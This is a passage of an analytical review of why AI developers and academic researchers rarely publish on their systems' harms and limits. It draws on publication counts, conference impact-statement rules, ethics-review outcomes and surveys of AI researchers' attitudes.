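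Safety evaluations can help a company show regulators that its model is safe. Delaney and colleagues point out that a company that designs its own tests can make them easy to pass. *Anti-Regulatory AI* (2025) argues that companies use evaluations and alignment research to steer regulators away from binding rules and towards voluntary standards. This would explain why companies publish so many tests. But a company that sincerely wanted to know whether its model was dangerous would also test it, so the number of papers can't show why companies run these tests.

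Not all of the low counts are evidence of neglect. Delaney and colleagues knew of only one paper by anyone explicitly about control, so it is unsurprising that the three companies had published none. Google DeepMind had published relevant work on how AI systems cooperate, but the search missed it. Companies may also keep robustness research private because it could help attackers.

Incentives also don't always predict how much a company will publish. Rules that require AI decisions to be explainable would reward a company that was ahead in interpretability, but progress in interpretability might also bring those rules sooner, so the incentives could explain either many papers or few. Anthropic researchers pioneered work on model organisms despite poor incentives, perhaps because they thought it was important. Delaney and colleagues deliberately left such values out of their analysis.

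Strauss and colleagues say their results broadly confirm the earlier study's. The results can confirm the concentration on alignment and testing, but not the gap in post-deployment research, which the earlier study did not cover.

### Companies that publish almost nothing

Most AI companies publish less research than these few large developers. In 2026 John Ioannidis of Stanford University and his team counted the papers of all 317 AI "unicorns" (private companies worth more than $1 billion) that existed between 1998 and 2025. According to 许 (2026), in *超半数AI初创企业从未发表研究论文* ("More than half of AI start-ups have never published a research paper"), they included a paper only if a company researcher was its first or corresponding author, a sign that the company had done much of the work. They found 2,077 papers and preprints on all subjects, but none from more than half of the companies.

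Publishing was concentrated among a few employees even at the most productive companies. OpenAI received almost 40% of all the citations, but only eight of its roughly 4,500 employees had published five or more qualifying papers. The count excludes blog posts and technical reports, which many AI companies publish instead.

Nur Ahmed, who co-wrote the study of patent-holding firms, told the newspaper that drug companies can protect published findings with patents, while AI companies often gain little by disclosing technical advances. Google's 2017 paper on the transformer, the design behind today's language models, has become a cautionary example. Google patented parts of the technology, but nobody paid the company for it, according to Mohamed Abdalla, an AI ethicist at the University of Alberta.

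A start-up that publishes neither its methods nor its failures may be protecting secrets or saving time, so its silence is not evidence that it wants to hide risks in particular. Readers can infer a motive from a company's choice of topics only if the company publishes a fair amount, like the five that Strauss and colleagues studied.

### Other causes of the same pattern

Strauss and colleagues blame the gaps on commercial incentives and on a belief that AI could cause a catastrophe. One commercial incentive is fear of liability, which should make companies avoid subjects that are already in court. The paper counts seem to give this explanation little support. AI developers faced nearly 30 copyright lawsuits, and the five companies had only two papers on copyright, but the six universities, which were not selling chatbots, had only three. False statements by AI had also created legal risks,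 yet companies wrote about them more often than universities did.

The research's usefulness to the company better explains which risks its papers study. A chatbot that makes fewer things up is a better product, but one that is less persuasive or habit-forming may earn less. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* reviews studies in which work on explaining AI decisions won support inside companies when staff could show that customers wanted it. Publication policy could strengthen the effect. In *AI Politics 13*, Saunders criticises OpenAI's reported rule against releasing problems without solutions. Such a rule would favour papers that present a fix.

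Companies may also publish to attract staff. In *Human Capital's Role in Corporate Adoption of Socially Responsible Practices*, Ahmed and Jia (2024) collected the responsible AI principles of more than 8,700 firms and linked them to the firms' job advertisements, papers and patents. They argue that firms adopt such principles partly because AI scientists want them to. If firms publish papers partly for the same reason, they have a commercial reason to let researchers choose the topics, which makes it hard to tell whether those topics reflect the company's incentives or the researchers' interests.

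Researchers' tastes could produce much of the pattern even if management played no part. Researchers often move between companies and universities, and both groups may prefer problems with measurable answers. This would explain why universities also publish so little on persuasion, copyright and systems in use. Commercial pressure on companies can't directly explain the gaps in university research, although companies' influence on the field may contribute to them.

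Belief in catastrophic risk was an important motive for founding Anthropic, DeepMind and OpenAI, according to Delaney and colleagues. People who hold this belief tend to see the model itself as the danger, which would lead them to study alignment rather than everyday harms. But it should also have led them to study power-seeking, control and model organisms, and only four of the 80 papers covered those topics, compared with 31 on human feedback. This suggests that companies choose topics for their commercial usefulness, but the evidence isn't decisive, because the models of the time may have been too weak for much research on power-seeking. The 19 papers on interpretability, most of them from Anthropic, are better explained by belief in catastrophic risk, since the commercial benefits of that research are indirect.

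A fall in publishing between 2023 and 2024 is similarly hard to interpret. It was steepest at Google DeepMind, which was shifting from pure research to developing Google's Gemini models and was reportedly holding back papers for competitive reasons. But output also fell at Carnegie Mellon, Berkeley and the University of Washington, so company secrecy cannot be the only cause.

Limited access to data explains the gap in university research on released products better than it explains the gap in company research. Outside researchers must rely on incidents reported in the press, a few collections of old conversations, and their own tests of public products. Companies have the usage records, so a lack of data can't explain the gap in their research, although users' privacy may limit what they can publish.

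Strauss and colleagues propose giving approved researchers limited samples of companies' usage records and giving auditors deeper access under confidentiality agreements, with legal protection for those who take part. This could also help show why universities do little research on released products. If that research then grew quickly, lack of access was probably the main obstacle. If it barely grew, the more likely cause is what researchers like to study and what their field rewards.

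## What papers say about their own harms and limits

Most AI papers present a new method rather than study a risk, but they can still describe where the method fails and whom it might hurt. Few did so before conferences began asking for it. *The Values Encoded in Machine Learning Research* (Birhane, Kalluri and colleagues, 2021) examined 100 of the most cited papers from NeurIPS and ICML. Only two mentioned possible harm to society, and only one of those discussed it.

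### What authors write unasked

The 100 papers appeared in 2008, 2009, 2018 and 2019, before NeurIPS first required authors to discuss harm. Six researchers read each paper's abstract, introduction, discussion and conclusion, then rated how well it connected the work to a need in society and how far it discussed the work's possible negative effects.

| How far the authors went | A need in society | Possible harm |
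|---|---|---|
| No mention | 68% | 98% |
| Mention without explanation | 17% | 1% |
| Some explanation | 11% | 1% |
| Thorough explanation | 4% | 0% |

The team also read more than 3,500 sentences and noted every quality the authors treated as desirable. Good performance came up in 96% of the papers, generalization (working beyond the cases already tried) in 89% and novelty in 77%. None of the papers mentioned autonomy, justice or respect for persons.

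Pairs of researchers rated 40 of the papers separately and mostly agreed about both social need and harm. The choice of papers is a bigger problem, because highly cited papers often introduce general methods whose uses are hard to foresee. A paper about a program for screening job applicants might discuss harm more. The ratings would also miss a warning placed among the experiments in the middle of a paper.

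Papers without company authors also left out harms. Only 24% of the papers from 2008 and 2009 had a company author, rising to 55% in 2018 and 2019. Many of the others came from university teams that had no product to protect, although some of these teams had company funding. Publication norms and disciplinary identity explain their omission of harms more easily than trade secrets or fear of lawsuits do.

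In more applied work, researchers often do mention a social need. Jackson and Scott (2026) argue in *Towards Closing the Gap Between Moral Justifications for Research and Actual Impacts* that this can hide harm. They call it "sidepromising" when researchers develop a harmful technology, justify it with hypothetical benefits and play down the damage. Their main example is search and rescue. The phrase appears in 155 papers from one robotics conference over 20 years and in about 192 from another, yet only a handful of projects have built robots that can carry an injured person to safety. Some researchers cite search and rescue to justify robots with no evident use in it, such as one that rolls up stairs. Others work only on searching, and a drone that can find a lost hiker can also be used to find people to shoot. One set of training images for rescue drones includes people who are running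 or who seem to be hiding under cars.

Jackson and Scott also describe how responsibility for image generators got lost. The paper that introduced generative adversarial networks, an early type of generator, did not mention social effects, and neither did a 2020 follow-up. The team behind a later type, latent diffusion, mentioned violence against women but wrote that it was unclear how much their method added to the harm other generators already caused, so they could regard their own share as small.

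Jackson and Scott blame incentives for how rarely researchers write about the risks of their own work. Researchers need approval from colleagues, who value social progress, and money from funders, who in robotics are often the military. These pressures most discourage predictions of misuse from the people who know a technology best and are best placed to make them.

The paper on sidepromising, which its authors call a work in progress, argues from examples and doesn't measure how common sidepromising is. Some of the papers it counts mention search and rescue only in passing. Sidepromising also can't be the usual pattern in the papers Birhane and colleagues read, since two-thirds of those didn't mention any social need.

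### Why authors understate limits

A limitation in a paper's method can lead to harm. For example, if the pneumonia program described earlier was built using X-rays from only one city, it may miss pneumonia in patients elsewhere.

In *REAL ML*, Smith, Amershi and colleagues (2022) designed exercises to help authors describe limitations, and asked 30 researchers why they found this difficult. In interviews, 20 machine learning researchers looked for new limitations in a paper they had already made public. Six experts in neighbouring fields, such as psychology and research ethics, commented on the exercises, and four more researchers tried them on papers they were still writing.

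More than half of the 30 researchers raised the fear that admitting limitations would get a paper rejected. One said reviewers could reject a paper for mentioning too few limitations or too many, and disclosed only some to avoid giving reviewers "fuel". Another normally listed three or four. Two inexperienced researchers said their advisers had told them they listed too many. Several admitted playing down limitations because reviewers prefer widely applicable methods.

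One researcher knew of limitations that could harm society but left them out "because societal impacts aren't mentioned in other ML research papers". This is direct evidence of a publication norm, though it comes from one person. Another researcher had tested a model only on Western music and could have written two more pages on what that meant for other cultures, but thought machine learning researchers would consider them a waste of time.

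Some researchers left out limitations without meaning to hide them. Junior researchers in particular had trouble recognising limitations, partly because they had seen few published papers that discussed any. Others did not know which limitations to include when space was short.

The machine learning researchers whom Smith and colleagues interviewed had volunteered in response to posts on Twitter, so they probably cared more about limitations than most of their peers. The interviews establish that authors expect reviewers to punish candour, but not whether reviewers do. The fear also exists outside AI. Smith and colleagues cite similar findings from management and biomedicine, as well as a study in which only one of the 25 most cited scientific journals encouraged authors to discuss limitations.

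### How conferences changed their rules

In 2018, Hecht and colleagues proposed requiring computer scientists to discuss the bad consequences of their work as well as the good ones when they submit a paper. NeurIPS adopted much the same idea for its 2020 conference, requiring every paper to include a broader impact statement, which did not count toward the page limit. Authors who thought the requirement did not apply to them, for instance because their work was very theoretical, could say so. Reviewers could refer a paper to ethics experts, but the conference could not reject it on ethical grounds alone.

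In 2021, NeurIPS replaced the mandatory statement with a required checklist, explaining that authors wanted more guidance and flexibility. One question on the checklist was whether they had discussed negative effects on society. They could put that discussion anywhere in the paper, but it counted toward the page limit, which NeurIPS raised by one page. NeurIPS also gave itself the power to reject papers on ethical grounds.

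*Atomist or Holist?* (2022) reports that CVPR, a large computer vision conference, adapted the NeurIPS guidelines in 2022 and strongly encouraged authors to discuss the consequences of their work. ICML later began to require a separate impact statement, and offered a standard text to authors with little to say. Jessica Hullman's *A suggestion on how to improve the broader impacts statement requirement* (2024) reproduces this text, in which authors acknowledge many possible consequences for society, "none which we feel must be specifically highlighted here". ICML warned authors to think before using it, because anyone who later reviewed the paper's ethics could see the statement.

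In 2026, ICML still required an impact statement, with no length limit, for every paper except position papers, which argue for an opinion and should explain their impact anyway. NeurIPS still required authors to complete its checklist but not to write a separate section on impact.

In its handbook for authors and reviewers, NeurIPS (2026) addresses the fear Smith and colleagues heard about. It tells reviewers that authors should generally be "rewarded rather than punished" for being open about limitations and negative effects, and that answering "no" to a checklist question is typically not a reason to reject a paper. But the main text is limited to nine pages, so a paragraph on harm takes space from results. Authors can also submit a paper whose main contribution is to explain a negative result, which might suit a builder's study of a failed system, but NeurIPS says it expects the bar for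 these papers to be high.

The 2026 ICML review form, which *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (2026) reproduces, has an optional box for referring a paper to ethics reviewers over concerns such as bias, privacy and compliance with copyright and other laws. ICML also says that papers on applications such as hiring algorithms should acknowledge the risk of bias and, ideally, analyse it. This comes closer to requiring research on harm than a general statement does, but ICML expects the analysis only where it is feasible and "within a reasonable scope".

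### What authors wrote when they had to

The 2020 rule produced many statements. *AI Ethics Statements* (Ashurst, Hine and colleagues, 2021) collected them from all 1,898 papers that NeurIPS accepted in 2020. Only 185 (10%) effectively opted out, for instance by writing "not applicable". Opting out was rare in papers on applications (2%) and most common in theory papers (25%). NeurIPS had told theorists that they could skip the statement, but three-quarters still wrote something.

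Most of the statements were short, with an average of 169 words, or about seven sentences. In a survey by Abuhamad and Rheault, which Ashurst and colleagues cite, just under half of the authors had spent less than an hour on their statements, and the vast majority had spent less than two.

Ashurst and colleagues compared how much authors wrote about benefits and harms by counting synonyms for "positive" and "negative". At least one synonym for "positive" appeared in 90% of the statements, and at least one for "negative" in 80%. The gap was larger between synonyms for "strength" (60%) and "limitation" (37%). The researchers acknowledge that counting words is crude. For example, an author who expects a method to help hospitals may never use a synonym for "positive".

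Company researchers were no more likely to opt out than university researchers. The opt-out rate was 7% for papers written only by company researchers, 11% for those written only by university researchers and 9% for papers with both. The difference may be due to chance, because there were only 122 company-only papers, with eight opt-outs. But if secrecy or fear of liability had made companies unwilling to write about harm at all, the rate for company-only papers should have been higher than the rate for university-only papers.

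The longest statement, at 4,337 words, was in OpenAI's paper on GPT-3, its own large language model. The statement discussed misuse, fairness and energy use. Some of the paper's authors had worked mainly on these questions, so OpenAI's decision to assign people to the job probably explains much of the length. Most company authors could satisfy NeurIPS with a few general remarks, so we can't tell from the opt-out rates whether companies held back what they knew about particular products.

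Nanayakkara, Hullman and Diakopoulos (2021) read a sample of 300 statements for *Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements*. The most common topics were bias (24%), reliability (21%) and privacy (19%), followed by the environment and interpretability (10% each) and labour (6%). Some authors left out negative effects or denied that there were any, and others discussed only the effects on their own technical field. Hullman later wrote that many of the statements were "fairly vacuous" and used words like "privacy" and "fairness" without engaging with existing research.

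### What happened when the statement became optional

After NeurIPS stopped requiring impact statements, most accepted papers did not include one. In *Examining Responsibility and Deliberation in AI Impact Statements and Ethics Reviews*, Liu, Nanayakkara and colleagues (2022) searched the accepted papers from 2021, including their appendices, for phrases such as "broader impact" and "negative impact", and found statements in 768 papers, or 32.9%. To check for missed statements, they read a dozen of the other papers and found no discussion of effects on society.

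The number of statements fell between 2020 and 2021, which is the best evidence that the requirement itself had produced much of the text. The rules changed for every NeurIPS author at once, so there was no control group, and public concern about AI was rising. That concern may help explain why a third of the papers in 2021 discussed social effects when almost none of the older papers in Birhane and colleagues' sample had mentioned harm. But rising concern should have increased the number of statements, not reduced it.

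It is unclear how much of the fall was due to the requirement alone, because NeurIPS also began to count the discussion toward the page limit. Some authors may also have thought that answering the checklist was enough. Comparing NeurIPS with ICML, which did not yet require statements, would have helped separate the effect of the rules from that of public concern. A commenter on Hullman's article suggested a stronger test, in which NeurIPS would exempt a random half of papers and see whether their effects a year later were any worse. None of these studies made either comparison.

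### Whether the statements were specific

Authors who still wrote a statement in 2021 often attributed possible harms to things outside their control. Liu and colleagues closely read a random sample of 231 statements. In 14%, authors described what malicious users might do, such as making deepfakes. In 18%, they described harm that could result from using the method in the wrong setting. Others pointed to biased data. Although NeurIPS had asked about negative effects, authors discussed positive ones in 36% of the statements, usually alongside the negative.

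Only 26 of the 231 statements proposed a way to reduce the harm, and in five the authors had done something about it, for example by designing a method that needed less computing power. More often, authors left the problem to the people who would use the method, their subfield or future researchers. In one paper on clustering, a way of sorting data into groups, the authors wrote that clustering in general could raise problems of fairness and privacy, but that their work should not add any new ones.

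Authors who blame malicious users or the whole subfield for harm seem to do so out of disciplinary identity, since many apparently think that harm begins where their own work ends. But they were writing for reviewers, and blaming others also helps defend a paper. In some cases they are also right. For example, a person who proves a theorem about clustering has little influence over what a bank does with it.

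Nobody seems to have published a count of ICML papers that use the standard text. The nearest figure is from NeurIPS in 2020, where 361 of the 1,898 statements had 60 words or fewer. Ashurst and colleagues classed about half of those as opting out and the other half as brief but real attempts.

Checklist answers can be equally brief. *Evolving LLM-Generated Features for Interpretable Classification* (2026) answers "yes" to the question about positive and negative effects and summarises its discussion in one sentence. It says officials could audit regulated decisions more easily, but people might rely too much on a language model, and using one costs more. The warning about overreliance is relevant, but the cost is mainly a drawback for the user.

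NeurIPS has also tried using a language model to help authors with their checklists. *Usefulness of LLMs as an Author Checklist Assistant for Scientific Papers* (2024) reports that one common kind of feedback from the model, which appeared 226 times, was to discuss social impact, ethics and future research more fully. This is weak evidence that the papers' discussions were thin, because a language model that has to suggest improvements can nearly always suggest more discussion.

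### Are authors the right people to ask?

One objection to impact statements is that they encourage speculation. A participant in Smith and colleagues' study compared guesses about risk to old health warnings for pregnant women, some of which frightened people for decades before anyone tested them and found no danger. Another participant wanted authors simply to say what they did not know. Jackson and Scott note that the NeurIPS checklist covers harms from a system working as intended, from wrong results and from misuse. Predicting misuse may require guesswork, but builders can measure how often their system gives wrong results and for whom.

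Hullman mainly objects that authors lack both the training and the incentives to describe the social effects of their work well. If those effects are hard to see, she argues, it makes little sense to expect a good account from people who have never considered the subject. She suggests that authors instead cite existing criticism of similar technology when they review earlier research. Authors already know how to cite other work, and critics have less reason than authors to say as little as possible.

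When Hullman described this idea to Nanayakkara, Nanayakkara pointed out that impact statements assume authors are in a unique position to comment on a method's harms before anyone uses it. The same assumption is a reason for wanting builders to study their own systems. Hullman accepts that authors know their work in more detail than most critics do, but thinks their incentives and training matter more.

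Hullman's proposal could produce a different kind of boilerplate. The reader who suggested the random test predicted that authors would copy the same few critical citations from one another just before the deadline. Authors could instead bring in people with the right training, as OpenAI did for GPT-3. In Abuhamad and Rheault's survey, 16% of authors had sought outside help with their statements.

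Other critics object that everyone has to spend time on the statement, including people whose work is harmless, while someone who intends harm can ignore it. But an hour or two is little compared with the time it takes to write the paper, and the thinness of the statements suggests that many authors put little work into them. *Atomist or Holist?* lists several other problems, including poor guidance and pressure from employers, but still supports the statements as a step toward making researchers accept some responsibility. Ashurst and colleagues argue that one year with little guidance was too short a trial to show what a requirement could achieve.

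### Whether the research changed

Asking authors to write about harm is partly a way to get them to act on it. Ethics reviewers are more likely to achieve this than a checklist, because they respond to a particular paper. Liu and colleagues read all 96 public ethics reviews from NeurIPS 2021, which covered 50 papers. Reviewers recommended adding material in 67% of the reviews and removing something in only 6%. They asked authors to identify or discuss a problem in about half of the reviews, and to help reduce the harm in 27%.

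Every author who replied was willing to accept at least some of the advice. One team agreed to replace an image collection that its creators had withdrawn. But authors awaiting a decision have good reason to agree with reviewers. The public reviews also come mostly from accepted papers, because the reviews of another 215 rejected papers remained private.

*Governing AI Research Through Peer Review* (Nishi, Laprevotte et al., 2026) examines what authors do once reviewers no longer have power over their paper. The study uses ICLR, which makes all submissions and reviews public, including those of rejected papers. Reviewers had flagged 2,498 of 47,893 submissions for an ethics review. The annual number rose from 107 in 2022 to 1,100 in 2026, at least partly because the conference was growing.

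Of the flagged papers, 1,857 had been withdrawn or rejected. Nishi and colleagues searched for later public versions of these papers and confirmed 446 matches by hand. They then compared the two versions of each matched paper to see what the authors had done about the reviewer's concern.

| What changed | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing relevant to the concern | 217 | 49% |
| Mainly the wording, such as the discussion of harms | 153 | 34% |
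| Both methods and procedures | 57 | 13% |
| Mainly procedures, such as consent or access to data | 14 | 3% |
| Mainly methods, such as data or safety tests | 5 | 1% |

In 83% of cases, the authors did nothing visible about the concern or changed only the text of the paper. In the other 17%, they made changes such as removing personal identifiers, adding safety tests or getting approval from an ethics board.

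These figures don't show how many changes the flags caused. Some of the 17% might have made the same changes anyway, and the study has no comparison group of similar papers that nobody flagged. On the other hand, it leaves out authors who abandoned a project because of a flag and those who changed a paper to get it accepted. In 2021, for example, NeurIPS made several acceptances conditional on ethical changes. A flag can also be mistaken. In most of the 25 review histories that Nishi and colleagues read closely, only one of the three to five reviewers had raised the concern, so ignoring it was not always irresponsible.

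The review histories help explain the lack of change. Authors often conceded part of an ethical criticism while reviewers could still raise their scores, then dropped the concession from the next version. Nishi and colleagues invited 25 authors to an interview, but only three agreed. One described peer review as "really about an editorial process", and another compared it to a coin flip. All three had changed how they presented their research more than its direction. Three people can't represent the field, but their accounts fit the pattern in the papers.

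Part of the problem is that by the time reviewers see a paper, the authors have usually chosen the question, collected the data and run most of the experiments. Adding a paragraph is then much easier than starting again. Nishi and colleagues want conferences to require an ethics submission early on, before the full paper. Funders can also act earlier by making ethics review a condition of a grant. When authors resubmit a paper to a new conference, Nishi and colleagues propose requiring them to tell it, in confidence, about any earlier ethics flags and what they did in response.

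But a review before publication can't show what happens once people use the system, and none of these conference rules requires authors to find out later. Jackson and Scott suggest two ways to get authors or others to check. Conferences could accept "outcome reviews", papers that check whether the promises and predictions in earlier work came true. Publishers could also put a time limit on promises. For example, a team that said its robot would be useful for search and rescue would have eight years to cite evidence. If it cited none, the publisher would delete the claim or add a note that it had not come true.

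## What AI researchers say in surveys

Authors who leave harm out of their papers may still care about it. In 2024 a team at University College London surveyed AI researchers, and two-thirds of those surveyed agreed that the people who create AI systems should be responsible for the systems' real-world effects. O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), who report the results in *What are AI researchers worried about?*, were surprised because developers of earlier technologies had often found it easy to leave responsibility to users.

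The UCL team collected names from 43,325 AI papers on the preprint server arXiv and emailed 99,516 authors chosen at random. They analysed 4,260 responses, which arrived between 20 June and 22 July 2024. Of the respondents, 77% worked at universities or research organisations and 23% in industry or government. A quarter worked in the United States, 11% in Britain and 8% in China.

Tech Brew's *AI researchers are split on how AI will impact society* (2025) reports that 54% of the researchers surveyed saw more benefits than risks in AI, 33% thought the two were about equal and 9% saw more risks. When choosing possible harms from a list, they most often picked misinformation (77%), use of personal data without consent (65%) and cybercrime (59%). The British public had chosen the same three in an official survey the year before.

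### Who the worries are about

The UCL team also asked an open question: "What one thing most worries you about AI?" They sorted the 3,718 replies by hand into 51 categories, placing some replies in two or three. Nearly a quarter concerned people using AI maliciously, wrongly, too much or too trustingly. O'Donovan and colleagues contrast these with a smaller number of worries about the technology itself or the people who make it. The table shows the categories they name for each group.

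| How people use AI | Share of replies | The technology and its makers | Share of replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious use | 10.6% | Hype | 5.1% |
| Incorrect or inappropriate use | 9.9% | Errors and unreliability | 4.0% |
| Overuse | 3.3% | Power in few hands | 3.9% |
| Uncritical use | 3.0% | Systems nobody can explain | 3.8% |
| | | Pursuit of profit | 3.2% |
| | | Sources of training data | 1.1% |
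| Total, counting overlaps twice | 26.8% | Total, counting overlaps twice | 21.1% |

Each worry about the technology or its makers is fairly rare, but together they are almost as common as the worries about use, so the contrast is weaker than it sounds. That total also leaves out bias (4.5%), keeping AI under human control (4.0%) and irresponsible behaviour by developers or users (3.0%), all of which could be partly the builders' fault.

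The categories are also not clearly separated. One reply under malicious use complained about criminals, armies and "profit-hungry corporations", some of which presumably build AI. In *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, Karanam describes reading the replies as the team's main coder. Few of the people who worried about misuse gave an example, and Karanam warns that the word "misuse" can make it unclear who is responsible for what.

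O'Donovan and colleagues see "some evidence" in the survey of a division of moral labour, in which scientists are responsible for the research and society for how it is used. For the X-ray program described earlier, the laboratory would be responsible for the program's accuracy, and the hospital for what its doctors did with the results and for finding out which patients the program had missed. Disciplinary identity would then also set the limits of researchers' moral responsibility, which would explain why builders rarely check how their systems performed in use.

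But O'Donovan and colleagues also found evidence against such a division. Two-thirds of respondents held creators responsible, and most wanted limits on the data companies use to train models. Perhaps many researchers accept responsibility in principle but believe that the worst harm will come from somebody else. The question about responsibility also didn't define "the people who create AI systems", so a theorist could agree that they are responsible while thinking only of companies.

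### Doubt among the people closest to the work

The UCL team took one of their starting ideas from the sociologist Donald MacKenzie, who studied how people came to trust figures for the accuracy of nuclear missiles. The engineers who produce such knowledge have doubts because they know how many judgments went into it. People who manage or depend on the technology but don't build it tend to be more confident. Opponents, who are further away, also have doubts. MacKenzie called the dip in doubt among the middle group the "certainty trough", and O'Donovan and colleagues use the phrase "distance lends enchantment" for the same idea.

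If this is true of AI, builders have plenty of doubts they could publish, while the managers who approve publication have fewer. O'Donovan and colleagues think their results support the idea, but the survey is a weak test because it did not include executives or investors for comparison. It also mainly shows that researchers disagree with one another, which they could do even if each of them were certain.

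### Attention to social science

Studying how a system affects people usually takes methods from outside computer science. The survey's full report, *Visions, values, voices* (UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation, 2025), concludes that researchers pay no attention to social science, although they hope AI will reflect human values. They also prefer to involve the public after a system is developed rather than during development, and they disagree with the public about who should be responsible for using AI safely.

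An earlier survey of AI scientists in the United States helps explain why concern might not lead to research. In *Scientists’ Perspectives on the Social Impacts and Regulations of Artificial Intelligence*, Bao (2022) asked how likely they, and most AI scientists, were to use input from social science in their work. Their predictions about most AI scientists were associated with how risky or beneficial they thought AI was, while their predictions about themselves were associated with their opinion of social science and interdisciplinary work.

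Scientists seem to expect worry about AI to change what their colleagues do, but it has less to do with their plans for their own work. This supports disciplinary identity as an explanation, because a scientist who sees social science as inferior or irrelevant may not turn to it however dangerous AI seems. However, Bao measured intentions rather than behaviour, and people who already work with social scientists may think better of social science as a result.

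### Company and university respondents

The UCL survey gives little sign that company researchers care much less about harm than university researchers do, a difference that could explain why most companies publish less on responsible AI. Company researchers were more likely to think that the public worries too much about the risks of AI. But both groups were about equally likely to want regulators to consider how AI affects different groups of people, and to name human extinction or a similar catastrophe as their main worry. In industry, 43% said companies should train models only on text and images whose creators had given explicit permission, compared with 47% in universities.

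Answering the open question, company researchers mentioned hype more often than university researchers (7% against 4%) and jobs slightly more often (9% against 7%). Almost none mentioned damage to the environment, compared with 2% of university researchers. Similarly, Ahmed and colleagues found more environmental terms in university papers on responsible AI than in company ones. Companies may discourage the subject, or people who care about it may choose to work elsewhere, but 2% is too few people to explain much of the difference in what companies and universities publish.

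The similarity between the two groups suggests that AI builders rarely publish on their systems' risks and limits because of employers' incentives and rules rather than employees' opinions. But the survey reached only company staff named on a public paper. More than half of the AI start-ups in Ioannidis's count had published nothing, so the survey probably missed most of their engineers.

### How much priority safety should get

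For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues surveyed 2,778 people in October 2023 who had published in six leading AI conferences and journals. Of the 1,329 asked about safety research, 70% said society should give it more priority, up from 49% in 2016 and 68% in 2022.

The question defined safety research broadly, and half of the respondents also saw an example about bias, which made no difference to their answers. Support for safety research therefore does not seem to depend on whether people think it includes fairness, even though including fairness greatly changes the number of papers that count as safety research.

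But Grace and colleagues asked what society should do, and respondents could answer without giving up any of their own time. Another question, which came closer to asking what they would work on, summarised the computer scientist Stuart Russell's argument that a very advanced AI system may give people exactly what they ask for instead of what they want. Just over half called this a very important problem or one of the most important in the field, but respondents did not generally think that working on it now was more valuable than working on other problems in AI.

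A 2019 survey on AI safety and publishing drew responses from 524 of the 2,652 NeurIPS and ICML authors contacted. A large majority wanted safety research to have higher priority. Most also thought that institutions such as conferences and laboratories should review research for possible harms before publication. Respondents strongly favoured always sharing a general description of a paper's methods and results, but were less insistent about sharing the code, training data or finished model.

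These views on openness would not stop a builder from publishing a study of failures. Such a study needs a description of the system and an account of what went wrong, the parts researchers were most willing to share. For example, a builder could describe the patients an X-ray program missed without releasing the program.

### Whom risk specialists hold responsible

Specialists in AI risk put most of the responsibility on builders and governments. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues recruited 272 experts from 37 countries for a Delphi study. In this kind of study, a panel answers the same questions several times and sees other members' anonymous answers and reasons between rounds. The three rounds ran from September to November 2025, and 214 experts completed all of them.

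The experts rated how responsible seven kinds of actor were for addressing each of 24 risks, from discrimination to weapons, on a scale from 1 (not at all responsible) to 5 (primarily responsible). For nearly every risk, the median rating for developers of general-purpose AI was 4 or 5, and governments, regulators and standards bodies scored about the same. Members of the public whom AI affects usually got a 2 or 3, and the experts rated users moderately responsible at most. One expert compared AI with social media, where individuals share false stories but the platforms are the best place to intervene.

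A person can fear what criminals will do with a chatbot and still expect its maker to prevent it, so the panel's view of users need not contradict the worries in the UCL survey. Saeri and colleagues also used a single rating to cover who ought to act, who is able to, and who helps cause the harm. A high score for developers may partly reflect their technical ability to fix the problem.

Saeri and colleagues doubt that developers will act on this responsibility voluntarily. A company that slows down to make its system safer bears the whole burden, while everyone shares the benefit and competitors may get ahead. Their argument is about safety measures, but it also applies to publishing a product's failures, since rivals can learn from the report without doing the work themselves.

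We can't treat the panel's answers as the opinion of AI builders. Saeri and colleagues chose people who knew about the harms of AI, including policy advisers and governance specialists, and let some nominate themselves. They acknowledge that such people may worry more than other experts.

### The gap between attitudes and papers

Most researchers say that safety deserves more attention and that creators are responsible for what their systems do, but few papers examine the effects of systems in use. This gap is easy to exaggerate, because researchers can want more safety work without wanting to do it themselves, just as many people want more money for cancer research without wanting to become cancer researchers. The 70% who want more priority for safety also include anyone who would raise its share of AI research only from 2% to 4%. Safety's share of papers at the leading conferences has risen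 steeply since 2019, so publishing may partly have followed opinion after a delay.

Holding creators responsible is also different from expecting them to publish. Someone who says creators are responsible may mean that a company should pay compensation or repair its product, which it can do without publishing a paper.

Most of the NeurIPS and ICML authors who took part in the 2019 survey supported a review for harms before publication. In 2021, when NeurIPS no longer required a separate impact statement, only about a third of its accepted papers had one. The two groups were not the same people, and supporting a review by an institution is easier than writing about the harms of your own work. But both results would make sense if authors want a rule that binds everyone and think that being candid alone would put them at a disadvantage. The authors whom Smith and colleagues interviewed feared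 that reviewers would use admitted limitations against them, which suggests the same explanation.

Staff may also keep their concerns from colleagues. Mousicos (2026), in *AI Workers Are Staying Silent on Safety in Meetings*, reports on a study in which AI workers kept quiet about safety concerns because they feared for their reputations. A concern that nobody raises in a meeting is unlikely to become a research project or a paper, so some of the shortage of published work may arise well before conference reviewers or company lawyers are involved.

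### Whether the answers can be trusted

O'Donovan and colleagues report a 7.6% response rate for the UCL survey, which includes everyone who started it. They analysed answers from 4,260 people, or 4.3% of those invited, so the two-thirds who held creators responsible were about 3% of those invited. If everyone who ignored the email was indifferent to the subject, hardly any researchers would care about it or publish on it, and there would be no gap to explain.

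That extreme case is unlikely. About 20% of the authors contacted for the 2019 survey took part, and they too strongly supported safety research. Grace and colleagues found that most groups responded to their survey at similar rates, although the people who answered in each group could still differ in opinion from those who didn't. If worried people had been especially likely to answer the UCL survey, more than 9% of respondents would probably have said that the risks outweighed the benefits.

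Still, people interested in a subject are more likely to answer questions about it, even if they are not worried. Margaret Mitchell, an AI ethics researcher who ignored an invitation to Grace and colleagues' survey, suggests in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that such surveys attract junior people and those "keen to have their voices heard". Junior researchers may have the least say over what a laboratory studies. If they are over-represented, part of the gap could arise because the people who answer surveys differ from those who set research agendas.

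Recruitment and wording can change survey results a great deal. *Do as I Say, Not as You Do* (Loakman and Lin, 2026) surveyed 76 people who research or develop AI, recruited through university mailing lists, social media and industry contacts. Of these, 46% thought AI's present effect on society was negative, about five times the share of UCL respondents who saw more risks than benefits. The surveys took place a year apart and asked different questions, and the sample of 76 is small. Still, the difference is large enough that readers should not put much weight on an exact percentage from either survey.

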